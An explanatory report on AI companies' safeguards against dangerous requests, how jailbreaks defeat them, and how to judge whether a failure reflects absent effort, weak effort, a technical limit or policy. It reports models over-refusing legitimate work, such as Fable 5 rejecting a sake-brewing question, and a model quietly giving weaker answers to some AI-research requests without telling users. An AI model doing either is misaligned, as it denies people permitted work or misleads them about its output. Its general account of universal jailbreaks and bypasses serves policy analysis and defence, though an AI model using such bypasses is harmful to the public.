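# Do AI companies have a real incentive to block dangerous requests? Telling an absent safety effort from a weak one

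## How AI companies block dangerous requests and how the blocking fails

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI run the most capable ones on their own computers and sell access through chatbots or through a programming interface that other firms use to build products. Some of the science and software engineering these models have learned would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The companies therefore publish rules on what their models may not help with and enforce them with safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help.

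The safeguards often fail. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Some observers take results like this as proof that the companies do not care, others as proof that the problem is hard. Either may be right about a particular company. To judge which, readers need to know what the safeguards are and what each one requires the company to do.

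### One request, step by step

Suppose that a user of a hosted chatbot (one that runs on the company's own computers) asks for help with producing a restricted toxin.

The first defence is refusal training, which takes place before any user types a request. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, the company trains it to decline certain requests. This requires a written policy that separates forbidden from permitted help, specialists who know what a dangerous answer looks like, and many example conversations on both sides of the line. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that for the biology part of this training it combined examples from real use with artificial ones built around threat scenarios. (A system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Astra is OpenAI's most capable released model.) OpenAI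 also trained Astra on hostile inputs that other AI models had generated.

Such training can make a large difference. On a fixed set of hostile prompts about the most severe biological risks, with all other safeguards switched off, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 10% of the time and Astra about 98%. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat the earlier models, and neither number is a refusal rate for ordinary use.

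A classifier, also called a filter, is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an influential design in which Anthropic's researchers wrote rules on harmful and permissible content, used them to generate large amounts of artificial training data, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. The work continues after launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Claude Fable 5, one of its leading models, consulting experts inside and outside the company, producing new training data, and retraining and retesting the classifier. Anthropic also pays for the computing power the classifier uses on each request, although *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the company has cut this overhead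 about fortyfold compared with one earlier design.

If the request gets through, further checks scan the model's answer as it appears. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to detect only whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs that harmful text is coming. These pause the answer while another check determines whether it resumes or stops. Engineers have to retrain and retune these classifiers for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models.

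Products respond to a blocked request in different ways. On Fable 5, the user sees a notice and a less capable model takes over the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Fable 5's checks also cover uploaded files and web search results, so a user can trigger a block with text they didn't write.

Because a person can try again after a refusal, companies also monitor accounts over time. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold goes to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company may then apply stricter refusals to that account, withdraw its access to biology or cybersecurity capabilities, suspend or ban the user, or, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement. This work requires investigators and people to hear appeals. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received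 35,000 appeals. Those bans cover every kind of breach of its usage policy, so they indicate the size of the operation but are weak evidence of how well it stops weapons requests. Both companies also need staff to vet the biologists and security professionals who get wider access through special programmes.

Finally, the company has to find the weaknesses in its safeguards before others do. One way is red teaming, which means attacking the safeguards with permission to test them. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated red teaming for Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. It also had four private firms attack the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch of Fable 5. These are the companies' own figures, and they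 measure effort, so a company could put in as much and still have poor safeguards.

### What counts as a failure

A harmless example helps with the vocabulary. Imagine a company that forbids its chatbot to give away the endings of detective novels.

A plain request is a forbidden request made directly, with no attempt to get round the safeguards, such as asking a chatbot to name the murderer in a novel when it isn't allowed to. If the chatbot refuses, but the user then finds an unusual input that makes it name the murderer, that input is a jailbreak, or bypass. A jailbreak may work for only one novel, while a universal jailbreak works for most novels. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

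The breadth of a bypass matters because a single answer rarely gets an attacker far. For biological weapons, OpenAI works on the assumption that a malicious user would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so it worries less about one stray answer than about a technique that keeps working. Anthropic similarly treats a bypass as minor if it only unlocks requests that the company blocks out of caution, and as most serious if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

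The opposite mistake is over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. The chatbot in the example over-refuses if it will not say who wrote the novel. Over-refusal is hard to avoid when information is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A full plot summary helps a student writing an essay as much as it helps someone who wants to spoil the book for a friend.

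Real cases have the same structure and much higher stakes. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate professionals. Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, often gets through, though the classifiers still stop a large fraction of it. Benign work, such as debugging, should pass. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

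Each layer has its own weakness. Refusal training can fail on inputs unlike those in the model's training. A classifier can miss dangerous content, and it may be built for only one category. The UK AI Security Institute's testers usually found safeguards outside biology much easier to get past, and they sometimes got direct answers to malicious requests without a jailbreak. Account monitoring depends on patterns, which take time to emerge, and OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread harmless-looking steps over several sessions and accounts. Companies stack the layers (engineers call this defence in depth), hoping that an attacker who gets past one will run into another.

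### Why published weights are harder to protect

Most of these layers require the company to run the model itself. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

On that copy, very little blocks the request from the earlier example. The classifiers are separate programs, and the person running the copy can leave them out. The company doesn't see the conversation, so it has no account to review or ban. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can remove it with few resources. The company also cannot fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

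Once a company publishes a model's weights, the remaining safeguards are mostly those built in before publication. The Institute points to early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while it retains harmless ones, but adds that nobody yet knows how well this works in practice. The company may still put every layer of protection around the version it hosts, so testing the hosted chatbot reveals little about the downloadable copy. Evidence of effort on that copy comes from how the company chose its training data, what it tested before release, and whether it considered keeping the weights private.

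### Four explanations of a failure

When a tester gets a model to produce dangerous content, any of four things may have happened at the company. An invented firm, Norvale, can illustrate all four.

A safety effort is absent when the company has made no serious attempt to block dangerous content. For example, Norvale sells a companion app whose terms of use forbid using it for help with explosives. But nobody trained the model to refuse such requests or added a filter, so a plain request gets a full answer.

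A weak safety effort is a real attempt that falls short of what others have shown is achievable. Norvale's main chatbot has a filter and refuses plain requests about explosives, but a bypass that has circulated on public forums for a year still works on it. Norvale's competitors block the same technique.

If a company uses the best known methods and its safeguards fail anyway, the cause is a technical limit. For example, Norvale's chatbot has every layer of protection against dangerous biology requests that the leading companies use, and outside firms regularly attack it. A team of specialists still finds a new universal jailbreak after weeks of work.

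Under a permissive policy, the company has decided to allow the content, so nothing has failed. Norvale's coding assistant explains how a well-known software flaw works because the company concluded that defenders need the explanation and said so in its published rules. A tester with stricter rules still records the answer as a failure.

The hardest distinction to draw is between weak effort and a technical limit. FAR.AI, which found very large differences between four leading models under identical attacks, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is a fair conclusion about the attacks it used, since every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers already defend against. The UK AI Security Institute also attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources companies put into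 them. But neither finding implies that enough effort would stop every attack. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of the current type. Both companies have an interest in that view. The Institute has no comparable interest, and its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

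A company that has made no effort to block dangerous requests can also look the same from outside as one that has chosen a permissive policy, because both companies' models answer when asked plainly. The difference is whether anyone at the company made a decision. A company whose model does badly on a test may be tempted to present neglect as policy, so a rule published with reasons before the test is much better evidence of a decision than one that appears a week after it.

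As with Norvale, a single verdict on a real company will usually be too coarse, because its products can need different explanations. Anthropic lets its model Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities at all access levels, but restricts such searches on Fable 5. Producing a list of newly found flaws could therefore be intended behaviour for Opus 5 but a failure for Fable 5. When OpenAI released two cheaper relatives of Astra in September 2026, it gave them the previous generation's safeguards, saying that their cybersecurity capabilities fell into a lower risk class. That may have been sound policy or a way to save money, but a bypass of the cheaper models would not show that OpenAI had neglected Astra. The UK AI Security Institute also partly attributes the differences it measured to companies' decisions about which systems get the most advanced safeguards.

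### Who has to judge, and what depends on it

Regulators may have to judge quickly whether a company's safety effort is weak or absent. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

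Anthropic says the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and reports that government testers judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from Anthropic, which has the most to lose. Still, its account points to a real gap, since neither the government nor the industry had an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

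Buyers face the same problem over a longer period. FAR.AI suggests that public bodies could require a minimum level of safeguards in the products they buy. A hospital or laboratory also has to consider whether a model refuses legitimate requests, and Anthropic currently advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. In a liability case, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care would probably consider which precautions were available and which of them competitors already used. This is close to asking whether the company's effort was weak or had reached a technical limit.

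Journalists and researchers influence how much the public trusts a company, and both bypasses and hidden safeguards can damage that trust. Fortune (2026) reported that within hours of Fable 5's release, AI researchers, developers and policy experts were objecting to a paragraph in its 319-page system card. The paragraph disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to certain requests about advanced AI development without notifying the user. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of such requests among those that should trigger a visible switch to another model.

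## What a persistent bypass shows about a company's intentions

Bypasses for well-known chatbots circulate openly online, and some keep working for months after they appear. Certain kinds of persistent bypass are good evidence about a company's effort, but persistence alone doesn't prove either that the company doesn't care or that the bypass is hard to fix.

### The argument that companies do not care

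Set out in full, the indifference argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The company has the money and the skilled staff to fix weaknesses in its safeguards.
2. The bypass is public, so the company knows about it or easily could.
3. The bypass has stayed open for months.
4. A company that was able to close a known bypass, and cared about closing it, would have done so by now.
5. Therefore the company does not care.

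People who argue this way usually leave the fourth premise unstated.

Some of the best-known evidence for the second and third premises comes from *Dark LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Fire, Elbazis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. They started with a jailbreak that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and found that it still worked on many of the leading models they tried. They then developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly all the models. When they reported this to the companies, several did not reply. Others answered that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

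Fire and colleagues call these responses inadequate, but they do not claim that the companies are indifferent. The journalist Frank Landymore made that claim in an article for the technology site Futurism, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, whose headline ends with "and the Companies Don't Care". His article does not mention that, according to the paper, the companies citing their bounty rules suggested other channels for the report. That suggestion could have been a brush-off or routine paperwork. The paper also doesn't identify the companies that stayed silent or the models that failed, so a reader cannot hold its findings against any particular company.

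Campaigners make a similar argument from a different kind of test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asked ten popular chatbots to help plan violent attacks. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude did best. Imran Ahmed, who runs the center, concluded that the technology to prevent harm exists and that "what is missing is the will to prioritize safety over speed and profit" (quoted in Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*). In slides about the research, Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union platform, also presents Claude as proof that guardrails are possible and their absence elsewhere as a choice.

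Ahmed has better support for the fourth premise than Landymore does, because one company's success shows that others could do more. But his evidence is about ordinary requests, so we can learn little from it about how hard it is to stop someone deliberately attacking the safeguards.

US Senator Josh Hawley told Tulfo and Liu (2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*) that AI companies don't want to lose profit and "that's what they care about the most". He was giving his view of the companies' motives while defending a bill to protect minors from chatbots, so his remark isn't evidence about jailbreaks.

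Tim Van hamme, a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, writes in the undated article *Jailbreaking*, "Companies do not care about jailbreaking, and we cannot (entirely) disagree!" He gives two reasons for partly excusing them. First, attackers prefer the easiest route, and downloading an open model with its refusals already removed is easier than finding a new jailbreak each time a company patches the last one. Second, a successful jailbreak yields little that a search engine or textbook would not. But he expects the danger to grow as models become more capable and autonomous.

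The article cites no evidence about how companies behave, and its first sentence credits them with "robust safety measures", so his claim is better read as saying that jailbreaks are, and for now should be, a low priority. Even that claim is dated, since the article is old enough to list a 2024 conference paper as forthcoming. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's tests, notes that outside evaluations have since found models highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. Also, not all attackers seem to look for the easiest route. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that a gunman had sought advice from ChatGPT before killing two people. If that is true, he used a familiar product rather than a modified open model.

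Van hamme also has a commercial interest in the subject. SecAppDev (2025), a training event for software developers, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at KU Leuven's DistriNet unit and co-lead of Blue41, a security company that grew out of the unit. Blue41's *Invited to OpenAI's Security Conference* describes the company's planned product as a platform for guarding AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In his article, Van hamme plays down today's chatbot jailbreaks, warns about more autonomous systems and ends by inviting readers to contact the company. His firm would benefit if readers agreed with him, though that doesn't make him wrong.

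### The argument that the problem must be hard

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on an online forum, draws the opposite conclusion. It is mainly about whether AI systems learn the values their developers intend, and it uses jailbreaks as a test case.

The essay argues that a model trained on much of the internet can tell people disapprove of giving out a recipe for nerve gas, and that nobody rewards the model for supplying one. Companies also face "huge economic/regulatory/reputational incentives" to solve the problem. Yet each time they block a bypass technique, new ones appear, and people break new models within days. The essay concludes that training has not taught models the simple rule that they should not help people cause serious harm. Instead, models have learned narrower patterns that produce refusals in familiar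 situations and fail in unfamiliar ones. The essay calls this inner misalignment, meaning that what a model has learned differs from what its training was meant to teach.

The essay includes no evidence for its premise about incentives, which is the important one for judging a company. The premise also has a qualification in brackets, "at least in appearance". This qualification matters because a company whose main incentive is to look safe might block only the prompts that journalists are likely to try. Bypasses would then persist even if better methods were available.

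One commenter objects that a defence can be feasible even if some inputs defeat it. The correct password opens any encrypted file, but encryption works because the password is too hard to find. On this view, the right measure of a defence is how much effort an attacker needs to find a bypass.

### What each argument takes for granted

A company that has a strong incentive to close a bypass and is able to close it should do so fairly soon. If the bypass persists, the company lacks a strong incentive, the ability, or both, but the persistence alone doesn't show which. The indifference argument is that the company lacks the incentive, which follows only if it is able to close the bypass, while the difficulty argument is that the company is unable, which follows only if it has the incentive. Each argument therefore relies on a premise that the other disputes.

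The company's wealth shows that it could pay for a fix, but if nobody knows how to make one, the bypass can persist even though the company wants to stop it.

The two arguments also tend to rely on different facts. Fire and colleagues found that one published bypass had stayed open. The forum essay describes companies that close one bypass after another while new ones keep appearing. A company that never reacts would produce the first pattern, but the second requires someone at the company to patch the bypasses. So "jailbreaks persist" can describe either neglect or a continuing contest, depending on whether the same jailbreak persists or new ones replace those that were fixed.

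A persistent bypass can be stronger or weaker evidence of neglect, depending on how much the attack has changed. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their techniques instead of copying them because they expect companies to patch the exact wording of widely shared attacks, while the underlying idea often still works in a new form. *Dark LLMs* reports that the Reddit method still worked on many models, which is fair evidence of neglect. It also reports that a more comprehensive version worked on nearly all the models tested, but this is weaker evidence because a company could have blocked the original and still failed to block the new version.

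The ability to block attacks is also a matter of degree. The UK AI Security Institute's testers broke every model they tried, but some took far longer than others. Xander Davies of the institute reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about ten minutes to break, using a public attack his team already knew. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, or about forty times as long, though Davies calls time a rough measure. He and the institute's trends report both credit the companies' effort, and he adds that smarter models explain little of the gain. In an attack competition that the institute ran with the security firm Grey Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted.

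If specialists can break every model, a successful break does not by itself show that the company is indifferent to safety. But if targeted work can increase the time needed to break a model from ten minutes to seven hours, a company whose model can be broken in ten minutes with a known attack cannot defend itself just by saying that the problem is hard.

### How far a bypass should change a reader's mind

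A likelihood ratio makes this more exact. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither explanation. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence should change someone's mind.

For this purpose, call a company lax if its safety effort is absent or weak, and diligent if it uses the best known methods. Assume also that its rules clearly forbid the content, which rules out a permissive policy. Then:

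odds of lax after the evidence = odds of lax before × (probability of the evidence if lax ÷ probability of the evidence if diligent)

In an invented example, 100 companies are lax about safety and 100 are diligent. Specialists find a bypass at all 100 lax companies and at 95 of the diligent ones, so a bypass is about 1.05 times as likely at a lax company as at a diligent one (100 ÷ 95). Of the 195 companies with a bypass, 100 are lax, so learning that a company has one raises the probability that it is lax from 50% to about 51%.

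Now suppose that a bypass has been public for months and competitors have closed it, but it still works at 60 of the lax companies and 10 of the diligent ones, a ratio of 6. Of the 70 companies where it works, 60 are lax, so finding that it works at a company raises the probability that the company is lax from 50% to 86%.

The table adds an intermediate case, in which the bypass is old and public but no competitor has closed it either. The last column starts from a lower probability, 20%, that the company is lax.

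| Evidence | Probability if lax | Probability if diligent | Likelihood ratio | A 50% probability of lax becomes | A 20% probability of lax becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists can find some bypass | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% | 21% |
| An old, public bypass works, and no competitor has closed it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| An old, public bypass works, although competitors have closed it | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 60% |

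When a bypass persists, most of the evidence that the company is indifferent comes from competitors that have blocked similar attacks. Their success shows that a fix exists, which the argument for indifference would otherwise have to assume. Timm and colleagues based their minimum standard for safeguards on this idea. In July 2026, they tested four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them and many for the other two.

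The ratio of 6 depends heavily on how often a diligent company would leave such a bypass open. If 30 of the 100 diligent companies did so instead of 10, the ratio would fall to 2. Nobody has measured this rate, and four models are far too few to estimate it. A diligent company may have judged that the bypass unlocks nothing serious, or that closing it would block too many legitimate users. It may also need time to fix it. Anthropic spent several weeks rebuilding one classifier for Fable 5, so a bypass that is two weeks old is much weaker evidence of the company's intentions than one that is seven months old.

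Multiplying in the ratio again for every further bypass would be a mistake. Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's model Grok 4.5 in a random search, and 385 when experts chose the combinations. But all of these jailbreaks drew on the same pool of 67 techniques, and the experts mostly hit the same weak spots as the random search. A long list of related bypasses may come from one or two gaps, and should count for little more than those gaps would.

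If a tester needs a jailbreak, the model must have refused the plain request, so it had some safeguard. The bypass is therefore evidence against the idea that the company did nothing, and leaves weak effort and a technical limit as the main explanations. Success with plain requests reflects worse on the company. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any jailbreak, while recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with almost none. A technical limit cannot explain that difference. Google may have neglected the problem, tried poorly to solve it, or decided to allow such content.

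A company can also be lax about one danger and diligent about another. The experts working with Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four categories, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3. Neither "xAI does not care" nor "xAI takes safety seriously" describes that pattern well.

Good results need the same caution. Passing a test is evidence against a company being lax only to the extent that a lax company's model would have failed. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and they state that passing their standard does not guarantee security. A pass also doesn't show why a company worked on its safeguards. Its managers may fear a disaster, or a large customer may have insisted.

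### Questions that separate the explanations

Anyone judging a company therefore needs evidence on the two points the arguments assume, and evidence of what that company has done.

1. What does the company gain by blocking the content, and what does it lose? The difficulty argument needs a strong incentive to fix this weakness, beyond a general wish to look responsible.
2. How much could a full effort achieve against this kind of attack? If even the best methods fail, the bypass says little about the company.
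3. What does the company say it did, and could an outsider check it? This bears on whether the company neglected the content or decided to permit it.
4. Does a plain request succeed, and do competitors' models resist the same attack in the same risk category? The answers help to tell absent effort from weak effort, and weak effort from a technical limit.
5. What has the company done when a safeguard delayed a release, drove away customers or cost money? Its choices in those cases are the nearest thing to direct evidence of how much it cares.

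## What a company gains and loses by blocking dangerous requests

A company pays the whole cost of a safeguard but receives only part of the benefit. If a filter stops someone from making a poison, most of the benefit goes to the people the poisoner would have hurt. The company gains only by avoiding the lawsuits, fines, lost customers and bad publicity the attack would have caused it. Economists call harm to people outside the decision an externality, and it is the main reason to expect companies to spend too little on safeguards.

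### A simple model of the decision

Imagine a company that cares only about money. It buys a safeguard if:

cost of the safeguard < harm prevented × share of that harm the company would bear

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm. If the company would bear 10% of that harm, the safeguard saves it $10 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. If it would bear 30%, the safeguard saves it $30 million, so it does. The decision changes at a share of 20%, which is the cost divided by the harm prevented. For society, the safeguard is worth buying in both cases because it prevents five times as much harm as it costs.

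The cost also includes any business the company loses. If the safeguard drives away legitimate users who would have brought in $15 million of profit, the total cost rises to $35 million, and a 30% share is no longer enough.

Very large disasters weaken the incentive further. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. On average, that again prevents $100 million of harm. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, which is 5% of the damage, however strictly the courts treat it. The safeguard saves the company at most $5 million on average.

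| Invented case | Cost to the company | Average harm prevented | Share the company bears | Saving to the company | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low share | $20M | $100M | 10% | $10M | No |
| Higher share | $20M | $100M | 30% | $30M | Yes |
| Higher share, with lost business | $35M | $100M | 30% | $30M | No |
| Rare disaster larger than the company | $20M | $100M | 5% at most | $5M at most | No |

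Real managers have to guess the share, because it depends on how courts, governments and customers will react to harm that may never happen. They may also buy a safeguard at a loss because they think doing so is right.

### Lawsuits over violence

Lawsuits are the most direct way to make a company bear more of the harm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 such cases against OpenAI by early September 2026. Most of them concern one mass shooting.

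On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' account of the events leading up to the shooting. OpenAI's monitoring software picked out her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because she seemed to be discussing and planning gun violence. The company's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI closed the account without alerting the police. She then opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

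Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part in the decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a report.

In November OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting, including those from the provincial government and the local school district. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company argues that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech. It also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, since it is not a licensed psychotherapist, and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court considered it a product, OpenAI could be liable for a defective design even if nobody was careless. OpenAI adds that none of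 the more than 10,000 messages it reviewed mentioned the school.

A second group of cases concerns a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow replies that free speech law cannot shield the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs have since amended their claims, and in late November *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too. Florida's attorney general is also running a criminal investigation, separate from the state's civil suit against the company.

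Neither group of cases has produced a ruling on liability. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, expects free speech law to be a major obstacle for the plaintiffs and says the cases could decide whether it covers chatbot conversations. In the model, a win for OpenAI on that point would push its share of this kind of harm towards zero, while a loss could raise the share for every chatbot company.

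A lawsuit can also hurt a company long before a verdict. On December 3 the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with limited redactions for material such as tactical advice on weapons. OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed, citing privacy law and the police investigation, but CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. Such conversations make harm unusually easy to trace, because a chatbot company may hold thousands of dated messages from someone planning an attack, while a library book leaves no record of which pages helped.

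The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs mainly object that OpenAI knew about a threat and didn't report it. Their cases therefore give companies more reason to improve account monitoring and police referrals than to make their models harder to jailbreak. But if courts hold companies liable only for threats that their staff noticed, a company could reduce its legal risk by monitoring accounts less closely.

### Governments and regulators

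Governments can impose costs much faster than courts. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic lost all sales of the model for almost three weeks. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company also suspended Mythos 5, a model for cybersecurity and biology research, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that this was the first known case of the government effectively telling a leading AI company to shut off a model as unsafe for the public.

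Any company that saw this happen has a new reason to test its safeguards before a release. It is harder to say how strong that reason is, because nobody outside the government knows what would trigger another order.

Fines are a more predictable incentive. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. If its managers see a 10% chance of the maximum fine unless they buy a $20 million safeguard, the expected fine is $30 million and they should buy it. California's law on advanced AI, which mostly requires companies to publish safety rules and follow them, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a single penalty would not justify the same purchase.

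In September 2026 Reuters reported that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Even if an investigation ends without a penalty, the company has to pay legal fees and its managers have to spend time on it. It isn't yet clear what the commission will demand from these developers.

US law still largely leaves it to companies to block dangerous requests. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," the Democratic congressman Greg Casar told Common Dreams. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them.

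The US government has also punished a company for being too restrictive. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to contract language that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which limits the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. The dispute was about what a government customer may do, so it provides little evidence about filters for ordinary users. But other companies could reasonably conclude that refusing requests carries political risks.

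### Customers, investors and staff

A business that offers a chatbot to its customers doesn't want news reports that the chatbot explained how to build a bomb. That gives AI companies a commercial reason to block such requests. But the same business may have programmers who want a coding assistant that never questions their requests, so on balance it may strengthen or weaken the AI company's incentive to block dangerous ones.

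The biology customers with the most to lose from strict safeguards are also valuable to AI companies. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) first lists users such as Benchling, whose customers use Claude to organise research data, and then explains how attackers might misuse the same abilities.

A safety scandal would hurt Anthropic more than a company with a different image, because Anthropic has built much of its public identity on putting safety first and sells that reputation. This also makes Anthropic harder to judge, since it gains from appearing safe as well as from being safe.

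Anthropic also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe its main risks, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. This gives the company a financial reason not to overstate how well its safeguards work, but it can satisfy the rule by admitting that they might fail. Shareholders also expect growth, which strict safeguards can slow.

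Kwon says that OpenAI's investigators chose their jobs because they care about keeping people safe. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases agree, but they allege that other people in the company had the final say. If the plaintiffs are right, a safety team's motives are weak evidence of what a company will do unless the team has the authority to decide.

### What blocking costs

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. For a hypothetical company that spends $2 billion a year on computing, a classifier that adds 1% costs $20 million. Before a fortyfold reduction like the one Anthropic reported, the same classifier would have cost $800 million. Better engineering can therefore lead a company to adopt a safeguard it would previously have rejected, even if its motives haven't changed.

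Classifiers that read the model's internal activity save computing power, but several of them may rely on the same internal signals, so an attack that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, discusses this drawback in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Developers could remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but Gleave says that few do because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of development. Experiments are much cheaper than full-scale training. He estimates that FAR.AI could nearly replicate the training of one small model for about $100,000 and of a larger one for about $2 million. Gleave also says safeguards need about a year of refinement before they are ready for a product. A company that waits for them may launch after its rivals.

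Over-refusal may be the biggest drawback, though nobody has published a good estimate of how many users it drives away. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, it classified the question as biology and moved him to a weaker model. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology questions entirely. Over-refusal can also weaken cybersecurity defence. According to Gleave, investigators of a July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model because the hosted ones refused to help them analyse the attack.

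How a company blocks requests can also matter more than how many it blocks. According to Fortune, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research requests would affect about 0.03% of traffic, yet the company apologised publicly after a backlash.

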